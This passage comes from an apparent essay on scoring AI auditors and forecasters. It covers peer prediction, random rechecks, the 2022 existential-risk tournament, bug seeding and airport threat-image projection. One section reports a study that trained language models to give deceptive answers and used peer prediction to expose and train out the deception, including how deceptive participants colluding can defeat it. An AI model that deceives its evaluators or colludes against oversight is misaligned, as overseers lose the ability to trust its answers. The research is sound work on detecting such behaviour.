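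Never flagging anything also remains an equilibrium, because an auditor whose peers never flag anything earns zero with or without doing the work. Dasgupta and Ghosh showed that a few trusted auditors can prevent this. If there is any chance that the peer is a trusted auditor, doing the work has a positive expected reward, and the other auditors don't need to know who the trusted ones are. But each point must be worth more money as that chance falls. If the peer is a trusted auditor one time in a hundred, each point must be worth $520 million to get one auditor who flags nothing to start doing the work.

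Researchers have since extended the method to reports with more than two possible values. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes one such version, now known as correlated agreement. A board could use it for ratings such as "no flaw", "minor flaw" and "serious flaw". Another version divides the reward for a match by a measure of the answer's popularity, so matching on a rare flag pays more than matching on "no flag".

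### Auditors who share a blind spot

All these versions pay for agreement beyond chance, but shared mistakes also produce agreement. Suppose two auditors have the usual 75% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate but run exactly the same test, so they always flag the same systems. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, each earns

2 × 0.064 × 0.936 ≈ 0.120

per audit, more than six times as much as equally accurate auditors who err independently. Yet the second auditor's report tells the board nothing new. Auditors could raise their pay just by buying the same software.

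The payment also discourages auditors from honestly reporting a flaw that every other audit missed, though that is the most valuable thing an audit can find. Suppose the standard test always misses one kind of flaw, and one auditor invents a test that finds it. The auditor's peers flag systems with this flaw only by false alarm, 5% of the time, which is less often than they flag systems in general. Reporting the flaw therefore lowers the inventor's expected reward by 0.028. Miller and colleagues' payment has the same problem, with an expected reward of −0.31 for reporting the flaw and −0.20 for keeping quiet.

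Miller and colleagues describe a related problem using the example of an economist who reviews research proposals alongside computer scientists. If the economist can guess what the computer scientists will think, that may affect the economist's report. They suggest asking reviewers to give each proposal a separate rating from each discipline's viewpoint. A board could similarly ask auditors whether a system is flawed and, separately, whether the standard test would show it. Peers' reports could provide a check on the second answer, but they can't confirm the first if none of the peers can detect the flaw.

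### Why spot checks can work better alone

Gao and colleagues studied students who grade one another's essays. Students can judge an essay's length and formatting without reading it. If they all base their grades on these features, they will agree almost perfectly.

Auditors could do the same by all flagging the 6.4% of systems with the longest documentation, even if length has nothing to do with safety. They would earn 0.120 per audit for almost no work, and the overall share of flags would look normal. Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that auditors who don't do the work have nothing else to coordinate on. Gao and colleagues proved that if doing the work takes effort, any payment based only on reports will sometimes make coordinating on an easily observed signal more profitable than honesty, unless the organiser knows in advance how honest reports should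 be distributed.

Their alternative is to have a trusted evaluator recheck a random sample of items. The organiser pays people for matching the trusted evaluation on those items and a fixed amount for the rest, without comparing peers' reports. A board could also plant flaws itself, so that it already knows the correct answers for such checks.

Gao and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, combining checks with peer prediction on the unchecked items requires at least as many checks as using checks alone. Their proof covers every peer-prediction method they knew of that works without advance knowledge of how reports should be distributed.

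In the auditing example, suppose each point is worth $10 million, an audit costs $100,000, and a check reveals whether the system is flawed. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction, an honest auditor can expect to earn 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.70, or 0.027 points, on a checked audit. An auditor who flags the systems with the longest documentation can expect zero. If the board pays only for checked audits, honest work is worthwhile once it checks 36% of audits. If the board also pays for agreement between peers on the other audits, it must check 86% before universal honesty pays better than coordinated flagging. Making each point worth $100 million lowers the threshold to 3.6% with checks alone, but only to 79% with peer payments, because the reward for coordinating rises along with the reward for honesty.

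Some practical evidence supports using checks alone. Gao and colleagues report that a version of their system worked well over three years in a large class. They also report that some experiments with peer prediction found that people reported honestly, but that participants in another colluded on uninformative answers.

Dasgupta and Ghosh had argued the opposite, that random checks are "very wasteful of effort" at the scale needed to give people the right incentives. The disagreement is partly about costs. Gao and colleagues treat rewards as free, which is reasonable for grades or website points, and minimise only the number of checks. A board that pays auditors in dollars also has to limit the stakes, and smaller stakes require more checks.

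Gao and colleagues also describe a compromise that Luca de Alfaro and others developed independently. The organiser arranges people in layers, checks only the top layer against trusted evaluations, and uses each layer's reports to score the layer below. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the top layer has a strong enough incentive and everyone knows which layer they are in. A regulator could check a few senior AI auditors closely and score the others against them, but the others would then have a reason to leave out problems that the senior auditors tend to miss.

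### The 2026 experiment with language models

In January 2026, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Developers often have one model grade another's answers, but a strong model may be able to fool a weaker grader. Qiu and colleagues instead gave models three roles. A source and a target each answer the same question, and an expert estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without the source's answer and then with it. The source's score is

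log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

The participants take turns as source and target. The expert only needs to estimate how well one answer predicts another, not which answer is right. Qiu and colleagues help it by including a few earlier questions with both participants' answers. An answer that carries no information scores zero. In the auditing example, this formula would give honest auditors about 0.009 per audit and silent ones zero, provided the expert's predictions reflected how the auditors tend to report.

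For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had four copies of the original model answer questions from a set of about 37,000, with one copy instructed to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many. Further training on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers restored most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues used correct answers only to measure the results, not to score answers.

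Qiu and colleagues then tested whether the scores could distinguish honest from deceptive copies of the same model. Models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it generally worked better as the gap widened. They argue that this is because a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and so relies more on the source. A misleading source then makes the expert's prediction worse, which lowers the source's score.

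The pattern is not entirely regular. An expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model above the deceptive one on 80% of questions. A 7-billion-parameter expert did so on only 53% of questions when judging copies of itself, which fits the explanation. But a 3-billion-parameter expert judging a model more than twice its size did so on only 44%, worse than chance.

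A high score is also weak evidence that an answer is correct. The correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion, while a direct judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

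Qiu and colleagues also varied how many of the four participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deception lowered a participant's score when one of the four was deceptive, but raised it when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honesty still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed with three. In other tests, the method worked when participants came from different model families or when honest and deceptive models were equally numerous, so it doesn't simply reward the majority. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general protection against collusion. Auditors who share a blind spot could cause the same failure without meaning to deceive.

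The experiment suggests that a board could make better use of auditors' written reports by comparing them to decide which audits to recheck, and basing pay on the checks. The models' answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long and included their reasoning, which gives an expert far more to compare than a single flag. Gao and colleagues suggest letting reports influence what gets checked, to catch coordinated answers with fewer checks. The board would still have to recheck some unanimous audits at random, because auditors who all share a blind spot won't disagree about what they missed.

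## Existential-risk forecasting tournaments: scoring by peers and by short-run accuracy

Nobody can yet check a forecast about the year 2100, so the random rechecks that can discipline auditors who report flaws won't work for it. Researchers who study threats to humanity have instead tried paying forecasters for predicting one another's answers and looking at who has been accurate on questions that resolve within a few years. The largest trial of both was a 2022 tournament in which AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times higher than people with outstanding forecasting records did.

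### How reciprocal scoring works

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed recruiting forecasters with strong records, splitting them into separate groups, and paying each person based on how close their forecast comes to the other group's median. Forecasters who expect the other group to work hard and forecast well can best predict its median by doing the same.

Their example has three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, find 100 million with a quick search, or build a serious model and arrive at 500 million. They win a prize only if all three answers match. Agreeing on any of these answers is an equilibrium, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. The organiser doesn't know which answer is right.

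Karger and colleagues rule out the two lazy equilibria by assuming that Anna always does the work, that Bob and Charlie know someone does, that the prize is worth the effort, and that everyone believes people who do the work will reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work themselves.

This argument assumes that the prize requires all three answers to match, but in practice Karger and colleagues pay for closeness to the other team's median, which one unusual answer barely affects. If each team has twelve members and eleven of them say zero, the median is zero whatever Anna says, so laziness is an equilibrium again. About half of each team would have to be like Anna to prevent this, so the result depends heavily on whom the organiser recruits.

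The paper also models how far forecasters would shade their answers. A forecaster loses α times the squared distance from the truth, because they care about being right, and π times the squared distance from the others' average, because of the prize. The best forecast is then

(α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π).

In the model, everyone's evidence is unbiased and nobody starts with a shared opinion. Forecasters therefore expect the others' average to equal their own estimate, and they do best by reporting that estimate. But if an auditor puts the risk of a failure at 1%, expects colleagues to say 0.1%, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth, the auditor's best report is 0.19%. A larger prize increases effort, but it also moves the report closer to what the auditor expects the others to say.

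Forecasters with private information have a similar reason to ignore it. Karger and colleagues answer that a large opposing team will rarely miss anything useful. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the same obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. However, whoever finds the article must also persuade enough teammates to move the team's median. An auditor who works inside an AI company may also know things that no outsider could find.

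### Two tests of the method

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained, randomly assigned to three groups. In one group, the five most accurate forecasters each won $100. In another, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, people who had excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments. The control group knew that the organisers would draw the winners at random.

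The main measure was the squared distance between a participant's middle estimate and the outcome. A secondary measure used all five percentiles participants gave for each quantity. Both were standardised against the control group, and lower scores are better.

| Group | People | Median error, main measure | Median error, secondary measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
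| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did almost exactly as well as Brier scoring, and both clearly beat the control, which had no incentive. But the two methods may not be equally good, because the standard error was about 0.05 in each group. The data are therefore consistent with a gap of roughly 0.15, which would be most of Brier scoring's advantage over the control.

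Brier scoring did better on the secondary measure (p = 0.03), but that result is hard to interpret because the measure rewards people for hiding their uncertainty. It adds up the squared distances between each of the five percentiles and the outcome, so participants would get the best expected score by giving the same number five times.

Honesty was also easier in the experiment than it would be in real use, because participants had to predict the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters who were competing to be right about the actual outcomes. If two groups of auditors were scored only against each other, neither group would be competing to be right about actual outcomes.

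The second study was closer to real use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 COVID-19 policies would save, and earned bonuses for matching the other team's median. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020.

The teams' forecasts matched each other much better than they matched the actual course of the pandemic. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 American deaths, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but about 317,000 people had died by late September. These errors don't prove their ranking of policies wrong, and later research supported parts of it, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But the teams ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single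 policy, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than what they believed. They put the difference at about 15% on average, which is small compared with the errors in the death forecasts. Shared mistakes seem to have been a bigger problem than strategic answers.

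Neither study tested forecasts of rare events. Participants in the first could start from the latest temperature or oil price, and the teams in the second were forecasting a disaster already under way. A forecaster choosing between probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for an unprecedented event has no recent value to start from.

### The 2022 tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, called measures based on other forecasters' opinions a "silver standard". They argued that such measures should be trusted only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or predict real outcomes. They also proposed pairing every long-run question with one about how other people would answer it, so that forecasters could get feedback within days.

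The Forecasting Research Institute used this approach in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Over four stages, they refined their individual forecasts and written explanations in teams, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

When forecasting for years after 2030, participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the reciprocal score depended on the predictions about others. Participants could therefore state their real view of the risk without lowering their score, but the score did not directly reward them for getting that view right.

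In the table, "catastrophe" means an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive. The last two columns give the medians for the 20% of each group with the best reciprocal scores.

| Risk from AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Best-scoring superforecasters (16) | Best-scoring AI experts (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
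| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 1.82% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 0.0003% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 0.088% | 0.24% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* acknowledged that months of discussion and payments for persuading others changed few minds. The experts may not have been typical of their fields. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

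Another reader noted that in a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in how many?") instead of percentages lowered the estimated risk of extinction by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that experts and superforecasters would probably be less susceptible. Even an effect a thousandth as large would cover the gap between the two groups on extinction by 2100. A board that compares auditors' probabilities should therefore ask them all the same question in the same format.

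### Are good predictors of opinion better judges of risk?

Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every cause. If that skill goes with good judgement in general, their estimates deserve more weight, but they may just have had more conventional views.

Hadshar reports a detail that favours the second explanation. Superforecasters got higher reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another at length, so they would know one another's opinions whether or not those opinions were right.

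People also tend to assume that others think as they do. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI expected other people's long-run forecasts to be higher than they were. Someone who holds the majority view can predict it well just by assuming that others agree with them.

That can't be the full explanation, because the best predictors would then hold views close to the medians they were predicting. On extinction by 2100, the best predictors in both groups gave estimates below both medians. The scoring may explain this. Suppose the true median is 0.38%, and each forecaster guesses the geometric mean of that and their own estimate. A forecaster whose own estimate is 0.03% will guess about 0.11% and miss by 0.27 percentage points. One whose estimate is 5% will guess about 1.4% and miss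 by 1.0, although both estimates differ from the median by a factor of about 13. If the organisers scored squared differences, as in the COVID-19 study, the more worried forecaster would score much worse.

Conformity and the arithmetic of small percentages could produce the whole pattern. The figure for experts also comes from only five people. A better test is whether people who give low estimates of long-run risk are also more accurate about events that have since happened.

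### The first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports the probabilities the groups gave to four outcomes. Three were scores on standard tests of language models, and the fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

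| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts would make the combination about 65 times more probable than the superforecasters' would. That ratio overstates the evidence for the experts because the same rapid improvement in language models produced all four outcomes, so they count as closer to one surprise than to four.

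Judging the groups only on these questions would also repeat the forecaster's dilemma, in which people who always expect something dramatic look wise after a dramatic event. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in climate technology too, and there they did worse. They forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have been more inclined to expect rapid change in any field, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on climate.

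Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Auditor C had the same advantage as the algorithms, so oversight boards should score a rule like "no failures" alongside their auditors, as Gilbert did with Finley's tornado forecasts.

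For every risk, participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their long-run estimates. This weakens the argument that lower estimates come from better forecasters but doesn't refute it, because 38 questions are too few to measure skill well. If luck accounts for three quarters of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which a study of 169 people could easily miss.

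A board choosing between two auditors with equally good track records couldn't tell from those records which to believe, even if their estimates of a catastrophe's probability differed a hundredfold. Track records can still help to screen out poor forecasters. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a far larger gap than any between the tournament's own groups. Records should also be more useful when they come from questions that resemble the auditor's job. Someone's accuracy on last year's monitoring failures is probably a better guide to their forecast of next year's than to their forecast for 2100.

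The board may gain more by combining auditors' forecasts than by searching for the best auditor. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, an improvement more than five times the gap between the groups. But the median didn't beat the algorithm that extended current trends, and combining forecasts can't correct an error that everyone shares. On the Olympiad question, for example, any combination of 2.3% and 8.6% would have been far too low.

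### Searching for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to find out why they disagreed about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other members of the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

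At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said the arguments they had heard were not why they had changed their forecasts. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

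This result weakens the case for reciprocal scoring. Karger and colleagues assumed that forecasters who work hard expect other hard-working forecasters to reach the same answer. These participants worked hard and exchanged their evidence, yet their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150. If a board scored two such groups against each other, each group would have to guess the other's opinion, and its own research into the risk would help little.

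The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's long-run estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations more than theoretical arguments, while its absence would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have progressed for several more years without these abilities appearing.

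Even so, the institute calculated that one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for a typical pair. Sceptics can be willing to raise their estimates sharply, but by the laws of probability they must think a sharp rise unlikely. A sceptic at 0.12% who would move to 10% after some discovery must think the discovery is at most 1.2% likely, because otherwise the sceptic's current estimate would already be higher.

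The two groups also tended to need different evidence to change their minds. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Their forecasts for the next thousand years, however, were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

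A board could use the same technique before an audit begins. Each auditor would list the findings that would most change their estimate, how likely each finding is, and what their new estimate would be if it occurred. The board could score the predictions about findings within months. It could also check whether auditors changed their estimates as they said they would. An auditor who said a successful sabotage test would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 5%, but stayed at 0.1% after one, would have to explain why.

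### Should governments use these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating these probabilities. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but no past events are comparable to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the frequency of small impacts, but there is no such theory of how AI and society will develop. Forecasters are left to rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

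They add that a government must be able to justify burdensome restrictions to the people affected, and that a forecaster's guess does not justify them. They do not object to companies using such forecasts privately, or to governments using forecasts of well-defined AI milestones.

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that evaluators can't use a track record to detect a forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F knows and reports every probability, while forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. By their calculation, an evaluator would need about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of ranking F first under the log score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

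These huge numbers depend on the example's setup. F and G forecast different events, so luck in the outcomes outweighs the small difference in skill, and G's floor affects only 1% of the questions. If both forecast the same events, and the evaluator counts only those to which G gives 1%, F has a 95% chance of scoring better after about 1,400 forecasts under the log score and about 1,000 under the Brier score. An evaluator can therefore detect exaggerated risks when there are enough comparable events. But at 30 independent AI systems a year, 1,400 forecasts would take almost 50 years, and human extinction has no comparable events. This lack of comparable events is a much stronger objection than the supposed weakness of the scores.

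Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring rules also push estimates upwards. They think an unsure forecaster will choose the top of their range because the log score penalizes a mistaken zero so heavily. But the best report is the average of the range. For someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, that average is 0.37%. This is the correct probability given those beliefs, even though it may look exaggerated at almost four times the middle value.

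Their argument about reciprocal scoring is more convincing. The 2022 medians are now public, so future forecasters can predict their peers by starting from those figures. Suppose we add a published median to Karger and colleagues' model and make it as informative as a forecaster's own research. An honest forecaster would then give each a weight of 50%. If forecasters care nine times as much about matching one another as about the truth, the weight on their own research falls to 9%, partly because they all know that everyone else will rely on the published figure. Forecasts could then converge over successive tournaments without anyone having learned anything, so a board that uses reciprocal scoring should keep earlier results secret.

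Defenders of these forecasts reply that people who refuse to give a number still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. Changes in a forecast can also be informative. On Metaculus, the forecast probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion, while some commentators were still ruling it out. This example shows that numbers are useful when evidence arrives quickly and the question soon resolves, but estimates of extinction by 2100 rarely have either advantage.

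How much the dispute matters depends on the decision. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, despite their eightfold disagreement about the risk. The disagreement would matter for a restriction that cost 1% as much as the disaster it would prevent, because the restriction would be worthwhile at the experts' 3% but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%. A government that imposed it would be relying on the experts' estimate, and should have to explain where that estimate came from.

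### Separating evidence from ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that a single probability hides too much, but proposes reporting more numbers instead of none. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star, so the evidence supports a probability of at least 1/6 for rolling a star, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. A single estimate might be 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from not knowing the other three sides.

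For AI, an expert would divide 100% among the evidence for a catastrophe (C), the evidence against one (N), and ignorance (I). Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N). An expert who says 25% could mean 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance, or 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. A policymaker might prepare for the disaster in the first case and fund research in the second.

Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 project could have agreed about the evidence for catastrophe. Both might put the strength of that evidence at 0.0005. If the sceptics put the evidence against at 0.4995 and the concerned group put it at 0.0015, their probabilities of catastrophe would be 0.1% and 25%. Nobody asked them, so this is only a possibility, and Lohn thinks their stated arguments suggest that they did disagree about the evidence. The remedy is to also ask experts how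 strong the evidence for the outcome is and how strong the evidence against it is.

Combining several experts' answers is harder. Suppose one expert has 15% confidence in a catastrophe and another has 20%. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If those percentages instead represent evidence against a catastrophe, one standard method gives a Belief of 4.2%, and another gives a Belief of 3% with a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of method can produce strange results and that experts have had less practice with these measures than with probabilities.

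The extra numbers also can't be scored against events. In Lohn's formula, the probability doesn't depend on I, so the two experts who both mean 25% would get the same Brier score whatever happened, even though one claimed to know everything relevant and the other almost nothing. An auditor could therefore claim near-total ignorance on every job without penalty. A board could still ask what would reduce the ignorance. If the auditor blames missing transcripts or an untested monitor, the company can supply the transcripts or allow the test, and the board can see whether the auditor's answer changes.

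## Software testing and airport screening: planting flaws to measure inspectors

A planted flaw already exists, unlike a catastrophe in 2100, and whoever planted it knows where it is. Software engineers have planted bugs since the 1970s to estimate how many real ones their testers missed. Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags to measure how well security officers, known as screeners, spot them. These methods can score an inspector within months, but only if performance on planted flaws is a good guide to performance on real ones. Planting flaws can also change how inspectors search.

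### Estimating how many bugs remain

Harlan Mills of IBM proposed the software method, error seeding, in 1972. Suppose a team plants 20 bugs in a program and gives it to testers, who find 15 of the planted bugs and 6 real ones. If they found the same share of the real bugs as of the planted ones, three quarters, then the program had 8 real bugs and 2 are still undetected.

The reasoning is the same as in capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals. A biologist catches some of the fish in a lake, marks them, puts them back and later takes a second catch. If a quarter of the marked fish turn up in it, the second catch probably contains about a quarter of all the fish. In software, the planted bugs are the marked fish. Let S be the number of bugs planted, s the number of those that testers find, n the number of real bugs they find, and N the unknown number of real bugs. If testers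 find both kinds at the same rate, then

s/S = n/N, so N = n × S/s.

In the example, N = 6 × 20/15 = 8. In an exercise from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones, so the estimate is 300 real faults, of which 81 are still undetected.

Small samples make the estimate very uncertain. If testers find 15 of 20 planted bugs, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for their detection rate is 51% to 91%. The number of real bugs they find also depends partly on luck. Allowing for both sources of uncertainty, the 95% range for the number of real bugs remaining is 0 to 10. If the team planted 200 bugs and the testers found 150, the range for the detection rate would narrow to 68–81%.

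A board would have to test each auditor on about 150 planted flaws to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one who finds 75% of flaws from one who finds 60%. That is still far quicker than collecting thousands of failure-free system-years.

The formula is accurate only if planted and real bugs are equally easy to find. If planted bugs are twice as easy to find, the testers who found 75% of them found only 37.5% of the real ones. The 6 real bugs they found would then be out of a total of 16, with 10 still in the program instead of 2.

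A team can estimate the total number of bugs without planting any by having two testers search separately and treating the first tester's finds as if they had been planted. If one finds 12 bugs, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same, the estimate is 12 × 10/8 = 15 bugs, of which they have found 14. But if the testers share a blind spot, their finds will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Planted bugs can expose the blind spot if they include some that the usual tests miss.

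### Do artificial bugs stand in for real ones?

Mutation testing plants flaws automatically. A tool makes one small change to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a multiplication sign, and runs the program's tests on the altered version, called a mutant. If a test that used to pass now fails, the tests have detected the mutant. The tool repeats this with many other changes and scores the tests by the share of mutants they detect.

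Most mutants are one-line changes, whereas real bugs often affect several lines and need complicated repairs. This difference matters less than whether tests that detect mutants also detect real bugs. Andrews (2005) examined this using programs with known bugs and large collections of tests, and concluded that mutants were similar to real bugs in how easily tests detected them. Bugs planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, so a team that used them would underrate its testers and overestimate how many real bugs remained.

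Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, ran a larger test with 357 real faults from five open-source programs. Mutant detection and real-fault detection could be correlated simply because tests that run more of a program's code detect more faults of every kind. The correlation remained after they accounted for this, though they also found some inherent limits to the method. Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*, still considered it unclear how far results on mutants carried over to real faults when engineers decide which tests to run first.

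A correlation is a reason to prefer tests that detect more mutants, but it isn't enough to justify using mutants in Mills's formula, which requires tests to detect mutants and real faults at the same rate.

### Projecting weapons into X-rays of real bags

Scoring airport screeners poses the same problem as scoring AI auditors, since a screener may never see a real bomb. The usual solution is threat image projection, in which a computer adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

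These systems typically add a threat image to 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the computer immediately reveals whether it had added one. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without the image; otherwise, officers search the bag. A message also appears when the screener misses a threat image, according to Hofer and Schwaninger in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*.

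Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that under EU rules, screeners at many airports who detect less than a minimum share of projected images must retrain and pass a test before they can resume screening. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

Buser and colleagues studied how many images a fair score requires, using almost 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. They measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. If a score has reliability r, multiplying the number of images by k raises its reliability to

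kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

In the first six months, scores based on 93 images per screener had a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. Researchers recommend at least 0.8 when someone could be sent for retraining because of their score. Reaching 0.8 took 159 images per screener, and reaching 0.9 took 357.

By the last six months, reaching the same three levels took 189, 324 and 728 images, and no screener had seen that many as 728. The average detection rate had risen over the four years, so most screeners were close to the maximum and the score could no longer separate them well. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at finding weapons or had memorised the images. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

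Some images also look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from their own airport. After correcting for the extra missed images in the sample, the researchers found that 34% had a visible artefact or showed an unrealistic scenario. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay in an unrealistic place, such as on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with the weapon added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with it added to a bag. Screeners might learn to look for artefacts instead of weapons, which would raise their scores and make passengers less safe.

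### Why people miss rare targets

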